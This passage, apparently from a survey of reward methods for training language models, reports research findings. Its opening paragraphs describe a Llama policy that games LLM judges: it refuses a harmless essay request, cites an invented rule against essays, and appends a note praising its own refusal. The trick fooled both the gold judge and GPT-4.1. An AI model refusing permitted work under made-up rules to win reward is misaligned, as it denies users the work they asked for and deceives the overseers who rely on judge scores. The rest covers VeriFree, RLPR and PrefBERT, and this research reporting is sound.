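Using larger judges without reasoning only delayed reward hacking, and adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge less often than the much larger judges without reasoning did, yet the policies trained with it got far higher scores from the gold judge. This seems to be another case of a judge working better in training despite doing worse on a fixed test.

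The gold judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, because the Llama policy had learned how to get high scores for bad responses. When asked for a short essay on good habits, it refused, cited an invented rule against writing essays, marked the end of its response, and then added a note praising the refusal. Liu, Yu and colleagues found the same strategy throughout the 100 or so examples they inspected. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against this trick didn't help.

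The trick also worked on a judge not used in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, slightly above DeepSeek-R1. A policy trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. The Qwen policies scored much lower on the benchmark, so finding such a strong exploit also depends on the policy.

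A likely explanation is that the small judges learned the gold judge's blind spots along with its reasoning, so a response that fooled one also fooled the other. Training with judges that skipped the imitation stage led to ordinary reward hacking, which the gold judge could detect. If this explanation is right, a stronger judge's rising score is weak evidence of quality when the training judge learned from that judge. Using a panel of judges from several companies, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, probably reduces this risk. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and the gold judge, so the GPT-4.1 result doesn't show whether such a panel would have caught the trick, and someone still has to read the responses.

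### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

Some open-ended questions have a trusted answer but no reliable way to check whether a differently worded answer matches it. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes VeriFree, which needs no checker. The policy writes only its reasoning $z$. The training system then appends the reference answer $y^*$ and uses the policy's probability of that answer as the reward.

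If exactly one string is correct, this equals the average reward from exact matching:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,z)}\big[\mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\}\big] = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

Suppose the policy has finished reasoning about 17 × 24 and would answer 408 with probability 0.9. An exact-match verifier would give a reward of 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, while VeriFree gives 0.9 every time. The expected gradient is the same, but VeriFree removes the noise from sampling the final answer. Even a group of wrong answers can provide a signal, because some reasoning makes the reference answer more likely than other reasoning does.

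VeriFree also trains the policy to give the reference answer after its reasoning, weighting this training by the probability the policy assigns to that answer. If the reasoning ends with 7 apples and the reference answer is 6, the weight is small, so training only weakly teaches the policy to contradict its own reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues used VeriFree, a method that needs no verifier model, to train Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 61,000 questions from many subjects. The models scored 46.9%, 63.5% and 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 47.0%, 63.0% and 65.9% when a 1.5-billion-parameter model served as the verifier. VeriFree did about as well without the compute needed to run a second model or the risk of a policy learning to exploit its errors.

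Because of this equivalence, VeriFree inherits the false negatives of exact matching, such as a low reward for 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2. Adding equivalent answers to the mathematics data improved results only slightly, perhaps because a policy can learn the expected format. Longer answers are a bigger problem, because a policy that gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.8 gives the whole answer a probability of about two in ten billion. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with answers shorter than seven tokens.

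*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the average probability of the reference answer's tokens as the reward, instead of their product. If a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but raises the average only from 0.537 to 0.550. One unexpected synonym therefore no longer pushes the reward close to zero. But the average, unlike the product, doesn't equal the expected score from an exact-match verifier, and it can give too little weight to a decisive word. If only one token in a ten-token answer distinguishes "increases" from "decreases", that token can change the reward by at most 0.1.

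RLPR subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning from each response's score, then sets negative results to zero. The subtracted score is the same for every response to a prompt, so subtracting the group mean in GRPO would cancel it anyway, except when negative results are set to zero. RLPR also skips prompts whose rewards vary little, much like the filter in *RAGEN-2*.

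Yu and colleagues trained on questions outside mathematics and report averages over seven reasoning benchmarks:

| Reward | Gemma2-2B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 19.9 | 35.6 | 40.9 |
| Rule-based verifier | 25.3 | 38.5 | 52.6 |
| Trained verifier model | – | – | 52.0 |
| VeriFree | – | – | 49.4 |
| RLPR | 26.0 | 42.3 | 53.6 |

The gains over a rule-based verifier are small for Gemma and Qwen but larger for Llama. Gupta and Joshi report that on general questions, RLPR's reward ranks a correct response above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based verifier and 69% for a verifier model, counting ties as half. They also warn that a method's scores differ between papers because the papers use different graders.

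### Small scorers for longer answers

When the reference answer is a paragraph, a small trained scorer is another option. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefBERT, a network with 150 million parameters. It was trained on about 19,000 answers, each with a reference answer and a quality rating from 1 to 5. PrefBERT predicts the rating of a new response by comparing it with the reference, and GRPO uses the predicted rating as the reward.

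They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on explanations, general instructions and longer texts, and GPT-4 rated the results from 1 to 5:

| Reward | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| Word overlap with the reference (ROUGE-L) | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| Similarity of word embeddings (BERTScore) | 2.47 | 3.49 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 |
| Reward model, 3B | 3.79 | 3.99 |

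Rewarding similarity to the reference answer made both models worse, while PrefBERT nearly matched a reward model 20 times its size. In a human evaluation, policies trained with the larger reward model tended to give long-winded answers, which may have inflated GPT-4's ratings of them. Training lasted only one pass over the data, so the results don't show how well PrefBERT would work in longer training. PrefBERT also isn't given the question, so it may underrate a good answer that takes a different approach from the reference.
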